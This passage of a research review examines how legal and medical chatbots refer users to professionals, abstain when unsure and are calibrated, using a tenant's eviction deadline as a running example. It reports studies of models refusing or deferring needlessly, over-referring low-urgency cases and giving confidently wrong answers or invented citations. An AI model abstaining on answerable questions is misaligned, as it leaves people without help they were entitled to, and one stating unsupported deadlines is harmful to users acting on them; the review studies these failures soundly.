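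Seventy-seven participants shared their conversations. JUSTICE has so far focused on what they asked and leaves the quality of the replies to future research. Planned follow-up interviews will begin to explore whether people act on the answers.

### Whether a recommendation changes what people do

A better test would add a referral to randomly chosen answers and record, weeks later, which users had contacted an adviser. The closest experiment is medical and predates ChatGPT. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people read out questions about medicines to four simulated voice assistants. The assistants replied with harmful advice that real assistants had given in an earlier study. Some replies, chosen at random, included a warning not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician.

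People who heard the message were much more likely to say that they would contact a health professional before acting. This is encouraging, but they said so immediately afterwards, when they could easily repeat its instruction and did not yet have to make an appointment. A tenant who intends to call a lawyer also has to find one who will take her case.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found less consistent results among 115 people who read 15 chatbot answers about symptoms such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the answers had disclaimers, some of which advised consulting a healthcare provider. The effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

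The most relevant legal evidence is Stanford (2024), a report by students in a law and design class on 43 interviews, about half held at a family courthouse in California and the rest over Zoom. Participants imagined coming home to an eviction notice, then asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google Bard about it. Afterwards, they chose their next steps from a list, most often calling or writing to someone. The other options were using a search engine, talking to the landlord or continuing the chat.

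When the project began in September 2023, all three chatbots generally told users to consult an attorney or a legal aid organisation. The participants' choice to call someone fits that advice, but many people who find an eviction notice would do that anyway, and every participant used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. "Someone" could also mean a relative.

The chatbot's answers came with warnings, but interviewees' average trust in it rose from 2.3 out of 6 before use to 3.4 afterwards. Several who said they didn't trust it still seemed to accept specific facts, such as the number of days an ordinance required, which is the same kind of fact as our tenant's 30-day deadline.

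The students also asked how useful various features would be:

| Feature | Average usefulness (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| List of websites with more information | 5.3 |
| Location picker | 4.8 |
| Checkmark showing that experts had approved the information | 4.3 |
| Warning labels | 3.9 |
| Government logo beside official information | 3.4 |

The students concluded that participants saw little value in adding warnings. That is a bit harsh, since 3.9 is above the middle of the scale, but participants clearly preferred features that told them where to go next or tailored the answer to their location. However, people don't always use the features they ask for. Bard already had a button for comparing its answers with search results, and no participant clicked it during the interviews.

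### How often chatbots recommend a professional

Two medical studies seem to disagree about whether chatbots still warn their users. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, but in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

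In July 2025, Reis and colleagues put 227 patients' questions to four models. They report in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a medical professional.

The main difference is in what the researchers counted. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a physician, which I call referral notices. Reis and colleagues mostly found referral notices. Grok 3, which both teams tested, gave no disclaimers in the first study, but in the second it plainly or urgently told the patient to see a professional in 89% of its answers. By 2025, medical chatbots seem to have largely stopped giving disclaimers while continuing to refer patients to professionals.

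The studies also used different questions. Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person, for whom a referral is an obvious answer. Sharma and colleagues included questions about drug interactions and test results. Both teams used the models through software interfaces, so they did not count the permanent notice that a chatbot's website may display below the conversation.

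These percentages should not be applied to law. The Stanford students described what the chatbots generally did in 2023 but did not count how often they did it. All three ChatGPT-4o answers that Schneiders and colleagues printed suggested getting legal help, but three examples cannot establish a rate. Companies have also replaced most of these models since.

All four models that Reis and colleagues tested on medical questions gave firmer referrals when the problem was urgent, and whether referrals do this matters for law too. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a plain or urgent instruction to see a professional.

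But the models also sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily. The published counts imply that at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions (57%) told the user to see a doctor, although the raters had judged that online advice was enough at first. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate to substantial. Patients who are told to see a doctor about every rash may start to ignore the advice, as people do with repeated security warnings.

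Legal urgency may be harder for a model to recognise than medical urgency. "I got some papers from my landlord today" doesn't sound serious the way chest pain does, even if the sender has 10 court days to save her home. Stanford proposes that the chatbot respond to words like "served" or "court date" with follow-up questions such as "what happens if I miss my court date?" That would strengthen the referral when delay is most dangerous, if the user knows to mention being served.

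### The shortage of affordable help

Even people who are referred to a lawyer at the right time may not get legal help. A 2022 survey by the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. The corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) still gives this as the latest figure.

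The 92% figure counts problems, not people, and includes problems for which nobody sought a lawyer, so it is not the share of referrals that fail. Cost is one reason people don't seek a lawyer. *The Justice Gap Report* (Legal Services Corporation, 2022) found that 46% of people who did not seek help for at least one problem mentioned concerns about cost, and that 53% of low-income Americans doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford.

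The organisations the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask them for help, which is a more direct measure of whether someone can follow a referral. To be eligible in 2026, a person living alone in most of the country can earn at most $19,950 a year. If our tenant earns $25,000, she is over the limit and may still be unable to pay a lawyer.

The supply of legal help could shrink further. The corporation received $540 million for 2026 and has asked Congress for $2.14 billion for 2027, but the White House has proposed ending its grants and providing only $21 million to close it down. There is also a shortage in England and Wales, where Solicitor News' *LSB warns of consumer protection gap in AI legal services* (2026) reports that about 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional help.

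Many people who are told to consult a lawyer would not know how to find one. In a 2024 poll reported in Legal Services Corporation's *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right*, 38% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they would not know how to find a lawyer for a civil matter, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. If young Americans use chatbots for legal problems as readily as young people in Britain do, the age group that sees this advice most often is also the least likely to know how to find a lawyer.

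The shortage limits what referral notices can achieve, even when they persuade people to seek a lawyer. If a legal aid office can take only 100 of its 200 eligible applicants, and chatbots persuade 50 more eligible people to apply, the office still helps 100 but turns away 150 instead of 100. An experiment that followed only the users who saw the notice could find that more of them got a lawyer, and miss the people they displaced. The notice might still reduce harm overall if the new applicants had more urgent cases, or if they arrived with the right documents and took less staff time.

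JUSTICE mentions anecdotal reports that British advice services are struggling with the growing number of AI-generated documents that clients bring them. If a chatbot sends a tenant to an adviser with a 12-page letter about nine claims, the appointment may be less useful than if she had brought only her lease and deposit receipt.

### What lawyers would have a chatbot do

Lawyers themselves are not especially keen on a bare recommendation to see a lawyer. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, held seven workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly American attorneys, academics and law students. The researchers collected 33 realistic questions, many adapted from a Reddit legal forum. Each expert chose a few and picked the best type of response from seven, or wrote their own:

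| Type of response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Content warning | A notice that the question may violate the provider's content policy |
| Refuse | No answer, and advice to speak with a professional |
| Empathize and refuse | Sympathy, but no answer |
| Retrieve information | Relevant laws and cases, without applying them to the user's situation |
| Help work through the question | The issues that matter, and questions about missing facts |
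| Help work through potential outcomes | A discussion of what might happen |
| Recommend actions | An analysis of the situation and specific next steps |

Most of the experts' choices were in the middle of the list. Few chose "recommend actions", and nobody chose "content warning". The example they saw for that last option was a notice about breaking the chatbot's rules, which would not suit a tenant facing eviction. The experts did support disclaimers, including warnings that the chatbot has incomplete information and that the conversation lacks the legal protection from disclosure that a client's talks with a lawyer have.

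The generic referral is in the "refuse" row, where it replaces the answer. Many experts preferred that the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first interview, so that the user learns which facts matter and what to ask. This could shorten a later appointment. The experts disagreed about how far the chatbot should go, and one objected, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

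Two experts also wanted the response to take account of the user's income, time and location, because a recommendation to hire a lawyer or travel for treatment is poor advice if the user can't follow it.

These opinions come from people who had seen the chatbots of 2023, and the workshops included no clients. Lawyers also have a professional interest in being the ones who give legal advice. Experts who used AI more in daily life were more open to tailored answers, which suggests the same group might accept more of them today, although 20 people are too few to be sure.

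For our tenant, a referral that follows this advice might read: "Contact the court's self-help center today. It is free. You may have as few as 10 court days to respond. Bring the summons, the complaint and your lease, and write down when and how you received the papers." Unlike "You should speak to a tenants' lawyer", this directs her to free help, gives her a reason to hurry and asks her to record the facts that determine her deadline. If the chatbot has just told her that she has 30 days, the 10-day figure also gives her a reason to doubt that.

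None of these studies compared a specific referral with a generic one. The specific version should work better because it leaves the user fewer steps, but it also contains more statements that can be wrong. A false deadline in the referral would do the same harm as one in the answer. "Contact them today" is safer than stating a deadline because it is good advice whether she has 5 days or 30.

### When the chatbot names the wrong firm

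AI tools can also name the wrong adviser. Alaska's court assistant invented a law school during testing, and even a referral to a real firm may be a bad one. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes a test by Edward Romain, the founder of the charity Blind Justice UK. Romain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the top conveyancing solicitors, who handle property sales, in the English town of Doncaster. All three put the same firm first, and it had been penalised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales.

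For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had closed seven months earlier. When Romain asked whether a firm in Norwich was a good choice, none of the chatbots mentioned that the firm had been fined for failing to replace clients' money.

Questions about three places are too few to show how often this happens, and a firm with a past penalty may still do good work. Recommending the closed firm is a clearer failure, because it would waste the time of a client with a deadline. The chatbots had relied on Google listings and review sites, some of which display an "SRA-regulated" badge as a mark of quality. The chatbots gave disciplinary information when Romain specifically asked for it, but few people looking for a solicitor would think to ask.

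A bad recommendation undermines one of the main reasons to see a professional. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, clients of a regulated solicitor benefit from professional oversight and an established complaints process, while people who rely directly on an AI tool may have neither. Blind Justice UK wants developers to make chatbots check the regulator's register before recommending a firm. It also wants the regulator to publish its sanctions in a form that software can read, and to stop removing decisions from its website after three years.

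## Telling a model to decline when it is unsure

Disclaimers and referral notices leave a wrong answer on the screen. An abstention instruction should stop the model from giving that answer, so the user doesn't have to doubt or check it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave every model they tested a typical instruction, which told it to be clear when it did not know an answer or needed more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

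Telling a model to decline when it is unsure works as intended only if the model has an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right and acts on that signal. The instruction also doesn't specify how sure the model must be to answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right might reasonably answer a quiz question but decline a question about a court deadline.

### When an answer is worth giving

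Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the prompt, along with a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its average score from answering is:

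p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when p − t(1 − p)/(1 − t) is above zero, where p is the model's chance of being right and t is the threshold. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

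| Chance of being right | Average score from answering |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

In a legal tool, the penalty for a wrong answer can reflect how much harm it does relative to the good a right answer does. If a false deadline does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the tool should give a deadline only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. For the court's opening hours, where a mistake means a wasted bus trip, 50% might be enough. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a fair objection for a general benchmark, but a court building a tool for one kind of case knows its users and their problems much better than a benchmark designer does.

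Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests, where a developer can tune a model to earn more points. A deployed chatbot loses no points for misleading a tenant, so the rule is only a request there. They leave open whether existing models would comply, but describe how to test this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether the model abstains more, and errs less, as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 90%, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

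### Confidence that does not match accuracy

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but a model has only an estimate. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers to 100 legal questions, but only 60 are right. With a threshold of 75%, it answers all of them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, it scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never answering. If its confidence were accurate, it would score 90 − 10 × 3 = 60.

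Too little confidence also lowers a model's score. A model that is right 90% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 60% would abstain on every question and miss the 60 points it would have earned by answering.

A confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the model's confidence is higher for the right ones, which even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that puts 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will either let every answer through or block them all.

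The later stage of training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Training that makes a model better at following instructions may therefore make it worse at judging when it is unsure, which an abstention instruction relies on.

For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 short cases on Indian contract law in early 2026, with the names, dates and places removed. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and its confidence from 1 to 10.

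| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or more | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Meta AI was wrong almost a third of the time, and every one of its wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 9. Showing users only answers rated 9 or higher would have blocked none of these errors. It would have blocked 3 of ChatGPT's 7 errors and 5 of Perplexity's 14, but these counts don't show how many right answers it would have blocked.

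The chatbots did worst on the last ten cases, which covered a 2018 change to the rules on when courts enforce a contract. ChatGPT got 7 right, Perplexity 6 and Meta AI 5. In one case, a buyer hired someone else to complete a broken deal without first giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the amended law requires. Perplexity gave a made-up notice period of 7 days, much like the false deadline in our tenant's case. In another case, Meta AI gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 on a point that India's Supreme Court had reopened by recalling its own ruling, when it should have explained that the law was unsettled.

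John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments decided under the old rule outweigh the newer statute in the models' training, but they acknowledge that they can't establish this from the answers alone. Perplexity searches the web before answering, and this did not solve the problem.

The prompt probably made the confidence scores worse by telling each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and deliver a definitive verdict. The researchers accept that this may have raised the scores. They also say that their count of confident errors is not a formal measure of calibration, and a 9 on a ten-point scale needn't mean a 90% chance of being right. But a confidence threshold for declining to answer is useful only if the scores vary, and these were bunched near the top.

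### An instruction, an external gate and both

A developer who distrusts the model's judgment can add a separate program, called a gate, that blocks doubtful answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to decline when unsure, a gate, both, and neither.

The main test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. In the first group, the text supplied with the question contained the answer. In the other four groups, respectively, the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, and the user demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. Three OpenAI models received all 50 questions under each of the four conditions, making 600 trials.

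The gate used three measurements, each from 0 to 1. It measured how well three responses to the question agreed, then rephrased the question and measured how much the answer changed. It also calculated what share of the answer's main words appeared in the supplied text. It subtracted the average of the three from 1 and blocked the answer if the result was above 0.55.

| Share of the 50 questions with a hallucinated answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
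|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction to decline when unsure accounted for most of the effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it failed mainly on questions whose sources contradicted each other. It also made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each decline one of the ten questions they could have answered from the text.

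The gate blocked none of the answerable questions, but with the two newer models it missed seven of the ten contradictions. Hintsanen traced these misses to the model choosing one source and keeping to it. The lowest scores among these answers were 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability under rephrasing and 0.26 for overlap with the text. Even an answer with all three lowest scores would average 0.46, giving a result of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

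This weakness matters for legal tools because outdated legal pages stay online. Suppose a tool fetches both the old handout that gives our tenant 5 court days and the court's page that gives her 10. If the model picks 5 every time, the gate lets the answer through because it is consistent and a source supports it. An instruction has a better chance of working here because both pages are in the model's context. Ideally, the model would tell her that the pages conflict and which one is newer.

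A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and gave the models no source text. Without a safeguard, the models answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, because it had no source. This standard suits a tool that should answer only from its documents, but it is too strict for a general chatbot.

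Hintsanen concludes that combining the instruction with the gate improves hallucination control. The results support this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the second test, where adding the gate raised abstentions from 62 to 100. They don't support it much for the other two models. In the first test, both had the same totals with the combination as with the instruction alone. In the second, GPT-4o mini answered two questions under the combination and none under the instruction alone. The combination should block everything the instruction blocks, so the difference must be random variation between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement from 6% to 4% in the first test amounts to one question and could easily be random too.

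A gate therefore seems to protect against a model that follows instructions badly, but it requires several extra responses for every question. All three models are now old, and neither test was about law, though a separate test of abstention used Colorado unemployment claims.

### Abstaining without need

Models can also make the opposite mistake and decline questions they could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested small, cheap models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on 1,000 logic questions. Each question gave some statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option, although every question had a definite answer.

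Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two question sets. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, the extra option made little difference.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new words almost as often. One response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers argue that training has taught models to imitate the surface pattern of abstention.

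Ling and colleagues also asked the models the questions they had abstained on again, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues treat as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But random guessing would get 50%, and models that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 66%. Under the threshold rule, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if the threshold is 75%. Many of these abstentions lowered the models' scores only because the test had no penalty for wrong answers.

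In about 41% of the abstentions, the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct answer. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the models classified the question as unanswerable, rather than beyond their ability, at least 94.6% of the time. A legal tool that made this mistake could falsely tell a user that the law sets no clear deadline when the tool had only failed to work it out. A needless refusal may also start an argument, since users often challenge refusals.

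Ling and colleagues tested an extra answer option rather than an instruction to abstain, but legal prompts can easily contain both, such as "Answer yes, no or cannot determine". A developer can check for the problem by running questions with known answers with and without the "cannot determine" option. Larger models were less prone to it, so this check is especially important for a legal aid office that picks a small model to save money.

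### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and still runs their benchmark. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. Models receive the abstention instruction quoted earlier and answer without search tools.

The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than partly correctly or by admitting that it doesn't know. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

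That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second for factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it does not lack knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The same instruction evidently works very differently on different models.

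Suppose four models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, they either guess or abstain, and they differ only in how often they guess.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 25% |
| 11% | 44 | 356 | 7% |
| 4% | 16 | 384 | 3% |

The first model gives almost 15 times as many wrong answers as the last, with no more right ones. If 3 points were deducted for each wrong answer, the first would score −108 and the last 552.

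Real models also differ in what they know. Artificial Analysis ranks them by a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong, and Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. Over 1,000 questions, Opus would give about 68 more right answers than Carbon and 128 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which must be true of almost any question about a court deadline.

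The net score deducts only 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and that is lenient for legal advice. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

There is less evidence for law specifically. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, while other companies' models led in business and health, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee a good score in law. The current breakdown by field also uses net scores, which don't separate how much law a model knows from how often it guesses. The questions are also nothing like those a tenant would ask. One example is which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case.

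The chatbots most people use can also search the web, which should help them find a published deadline. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests still reward guessing when a search doesn't settle the answer.

### A threshold the developer can adjust

Ways to reduce guessing include choosing a cautious model, training a model to abstain, and having a separate program withhold a model's low-confidence answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the last two in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

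An error count alone can mislead. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second. But the first leaves 95% of questions unanswered, and the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

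On that basis, a model trained to abstain made fewer errors than the same starting model with a separate threshold, mostly because its answers were better. With a good confidence estimate, the two approaches were about equally good at choosing which questions to withhold. In both cases, the starting model had got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training the model for accuracy and adding the threshold afterwards. Across three open models and three sets of general factual questions, this approach had error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower, on average, than three methods of training a model to abstain. It was modestly better than the best of those methods, with fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons.

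A court could set a high confidence threshold for questions about deadlines and a lower one for directions to the courthouse, then change either without retraining the model. The trained model offered little such control, because the share of questions it answered barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. However, the researchers' confidence estimator needs access to the model's internal activity, which a court renting a closed commercial model usually doesn't have.

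### Errors that pass every threshold

No confidence threshold stops an error when the model rates its confidence at 10 out of 10, so somebody has to catch it afterwards. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, who should be better at spotting such errors than most chatbot users. Three hundred of the students had come across a case invented by AI, 160 of them more than once.

Students who had come across several invented cases rated how often they checked citations by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that students may start checking after a bad experience. It is just as plausible that students who check more find more invented cases, since someone who never checks may not know they have seen one. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the students were also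 a convenience sample.

Although 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, 52.6% said they cross-checked AI answers only "sometimes". Most (71.1%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. If the researchers are right that people learn to check from earlier mistakes, a tenant facing her first eviction is at a disadvantage, because her first mistake may lose her the case.

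## Abstention in legal work: Colorado unemployment claims and legal research tools

A legal tool may decline a question for three reasons: its sources lack the relevant law, the user has left out a fact, or the law is unsettled. Abstention instructions usually don't distinguish between them, although the user needs a different response to each, as these hypothetical versions of our tenant's question show.

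| What is lacking | The tenant's case | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The tool has found a page on eviction notices but not the one on response times | State that the sources don't give the deadline, and link to the court's page |
| A fact | She hasn't mentioned how the papers reached her | Ask how she received them |
| A settled rule | Courts disagree about when the count starts | Explain the disagreement and the safest course |

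Abstention instructions clearly help when facts or law are missing, but how much they help depends heavily on the model. There is almost no evidence on whether they help when the law is unsettled.

### Unemployment claims with facts removed

The best evidence on missing facts comes from *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Colorado's labor department gave the researchers access to the materials it uses to train adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims. These materials set out which facts an adjudicator must establish for each kind of claim, such as one from a worker who quit or was dismissed for misconduct. The researchers used them to write 250 questions, mostly about whether a worker qualified for benefits. They left one to four critical facts out of 139 questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". The other 111 included everything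 needed for a decision.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. They gave each one the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance with every question. In the standard prompt, they asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention declining. In a longer prompt, which they did not use with NotebookLM, they added an abstention instruction to output "Inconclusive" and list the missing facts when critical information was missing. They also told the model to assume nothing unstated except that the worker was available for work, an exception meant to keep it from declining every case over a routine point.

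| Correct answers | Complete files, standard prompt | Incomplete files, standard prompt | Complete files, with instruction | Incomplete files, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems failed to defer in 70 to 92% of the cases that lacked critical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the worker ineligible in 94 of the 139 cases, although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. A wrong denial leaves an unemployed person without income, and a wrong approval can lead the state to demand the money back.

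The standard prompt probably made this worse, since a model asked for a clear determination tends to give one. The 15% average on incomplete files therefore reflects how models perform when the prompt doesn't mention declining. The instruction, which added only a few sentences, raised that figure to between 44% and 90%.

Afane and colleagues conclude that abstention instructions make models too cautious on cases they could decide, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 did become too cautious, correctly deferring about 83 more incomplete cases but getting about 19 more complete ones wrong. Gemini 3 lost only two percentage points on complete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds but was still not cautious enough, failing to defer in more than half of the incomplete cases. An agency that tested the instruction on one model and then switched to another could find that its tool behaves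 very differently.

Adding five established reasoning techniques to the longer prompt made GPT-5.2 less likely to defer correctly when a case was incomplete. The techniques included reasoning in steps and having several copies of the model debate. With them, GPT-5.2 deferred correctly in 49 to 64% of incomplete cases, compared with 90% with the longer prompt alone.

### From a checklist to a decision

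The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model look for gaps before it may decide. It runs in five steps:

1. The system extracts the relevant statutes, guidance and case law word for word, without drawing conclusions.
2. One agent, a separate call to the model with its own task, turns this material into a checklist of requirements and considerations.
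3. A second agent compares each item with the file. It marks the item as satisfied, quoting the relevant passage, or as unaddressed, and judges whether each gap is critical.
4. A third agent reviews the checklist and the comparison, and can overturn either.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the case. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive" and lists the facts that somebody needs to find.

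In one test case, an employer fired a worker for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. Colorado law sets five requirements for such a case. When the file covered all five, the models reached the right decision. The researchers then removed the information on one requirement, and the standard models still ruled on the worker's eligibility. SPEC output "Inconclusive" and identified the missing information, which an adjudicator could then request.

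Other requirements call for more judgment. In another file, an employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour because of budget constraints, and the worker quit within a week. The usual local rate was $32 to $38. The worker must have objected to the cut and not accepted it, and the cut must have been unreasonable. Under the state's guidance, the factors for reasonableness include whether the employer cut everyone's pay and whether similar workers accepted the cut. The file has no information on either factor. A checklist shows that this information is missing, but someone still has to judge whether it matters when the new pay is $7 an hour below the bottom of the local range.

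SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right. The same model with the ordinary instruction scored about one percentage point higher on complete cases, at 90%. SPEC's main drawbacks are the extra computing and detailed guidance it needs. A simpler version that did the work of all three agents in one pass scored 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones. A tool that can't make several calls per question could therefore still gain a lot from a checklist.

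Real files are incomplete more often than those in the test. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods would be even greater in practice. Whether it would be depends on which method SPEC is compared with. If 87% of cases were incomplete, SPEC would score 89% overall at the published rates, against 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the instruction and 87% for GPT-5.2 with it. SPEC's lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from nine points to two, because GPT-5.2 declines readily, which helps when most files are incomplete.

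Real gaps are also messier than the researchers' clean deletions, because a worker and employer may contradict each other or describe an event vaguely. The test didn't include follow-up questions, which would be the main benefit for a public chatbot. An adjudicator can telephone the employer, but our tenant's chatbot can only ask her. A checklist for eviction deadlines would include "How did you receive the papers?", which she could answer in a few seconds.

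### When the sources lack the answer

A tool can also have all the facts but not the legal rule it needs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers gave four models ten passages from a legal manual with each question and asked them to answer only from those passages. In half of the main trials, the researchers had removed the passage containing the answer, along with related sections.

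They then sorted the 2,400 responses into attempted answers, abstentions and unusable text. They counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer because the information was insufficient or uncertain, and as an attempt if it reached a conclusion, even if it also warned that the sources were insufficient. One of their examples of an attempt begins, "The context is limited, but the answer is likely no".

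This rule is sensible because a reader can still act on a conclusion that comes with a caveat. If adding a caveat counted as abstaining, "I can't be sure, but you probably have 30 days" would be an abstention, and developers could train a model to give the same unsupported answers with a disclaimer attached.

The rule is less suited to answers that are useful but tentative. "It is probably 10 court days, but check your summons today" also counts as an attempt, so when the supporting passage is missing, the researchers' scheme ranks it below a flat refusal, even though it might help the tenant more.

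An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the labels, and three other models repeated the work independently. The models agreed 99.9% of the time on whether a response attempted an answer. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the passages supported an answer, not much above the 75% expected by chance. The questions and reference answers came from experts, but no lawyer checked the labels.

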